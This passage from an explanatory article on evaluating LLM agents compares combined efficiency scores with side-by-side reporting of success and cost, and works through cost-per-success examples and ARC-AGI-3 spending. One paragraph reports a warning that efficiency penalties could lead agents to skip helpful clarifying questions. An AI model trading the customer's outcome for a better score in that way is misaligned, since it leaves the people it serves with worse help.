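The hardest objection to answer is that efficiency scores penalise useful checks, and no method based only on counts can fix this. Without a penalty for tool calls, the agent in the McDonald's run loses nothing for its 18 excess calls, but raising the penalty also lowers the score of the agent that compared travel times. Exempting a few calls only moves the point at which the problem starts. Someone has to read the calls and judge what each one contributed, which step labelling does slowly and imperfectly. The survey *Cost-Utility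 Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) likewise defines efficiency as whether an agent's use of resources is justified by its contribution to the outcome, and concludes that current research can't yet connect the two reliably.

Han and colleagues warn that an efficiency score could also push agents to ask fewer questions, even when a question would help the customer. Their comparisons can't show how serious this problem is, because annotators saw only successful runs. A clarifying question that prevents a failure is worth far more than its 22% penalty, but that benefit appears only in the success rate.

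### One score or two

A combined score doesn't show whether an agent fails often or takes unnecessarily long paths. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, an agent that succeeds half the time by the shortest path has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but takes a path twice as long as necessary. The second agent is clearly better for a job where failure is dangerous, but some users might prefer the first if a person can easily take over.

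The alternative is to report success and resource use side by side. *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, gives each coding agent a score based on three benchmarks and plots it separately against average cost, number of tokens and running time per task. On the cost chart, a line connects the agents that no other agent beats on both score and cost. An agent below the line is hard to justify on those two measures. The choice between agents on the line depends on how the user weighs score against cost. Bandi and colleagues similarly plot success against time for tool-using agents, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) does the same for agents that operate a computer.

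The user should choose how to weigh success against cost, because which agent is better depends on how much a failure costs that user. Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of tasks at $2 per task and agent B succeeds on 60% at $1 per task. Counting the money spent on failures, A costs $2.22 per success and B costs $1.67, so B looks better. But if each failure also costs the user $5 to fix, the average total per task is $2.50 for A and $3.00 for B. The two agents break even when a failure costs about $3.33, so no fixed formula can rank them correctly for both a user whose failures cost $1 and a user whose failures cost $100.

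Combined scores are still useful for ranking agents on a leaderboard and for giving a training method the single reward it needs. Anderson and colleagues wanted one main number so that researchers could compare navigation agents, but they encouraged reporting other measures beside it, such as collisions, energy use and the distribution of path lengths.

*CarryOn* (2026), which tests ways to manage an agent's context, takes a similar approach. It reports the success rate, the cost per success, and a combined score that gives 80% of the weight to success and 20% to success discounted for cost. The researchers chose the 80% weight, and readers who disagree with it can use the other two figures. All the cost figures include failed runs.

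Separate figures also matter when a combined score reaches its ceiling. *VISTA* (2026) reports the total number of actions on ARC-AGI-3 because runs with the same official score can differ in efficiency. An agent that finishes every level in half the human number of actions gets 100%, the same score as one that matches the human number exactly.

Even then, counting actions leaves out how much money a run costs. With the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's run at the highest effort cost $17,332 for the set's 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The model needed about half as many actions per level as people did, but cost roughly 25 times as much per game.

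Higher cost didn't always come with fewer actions or better results. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at the highest effort for $26,098. It may have done better for less money because more reasoning led to fewer wasted actions, each of which needed another call to the model. The scores alone wouldn't show this difference in cost.
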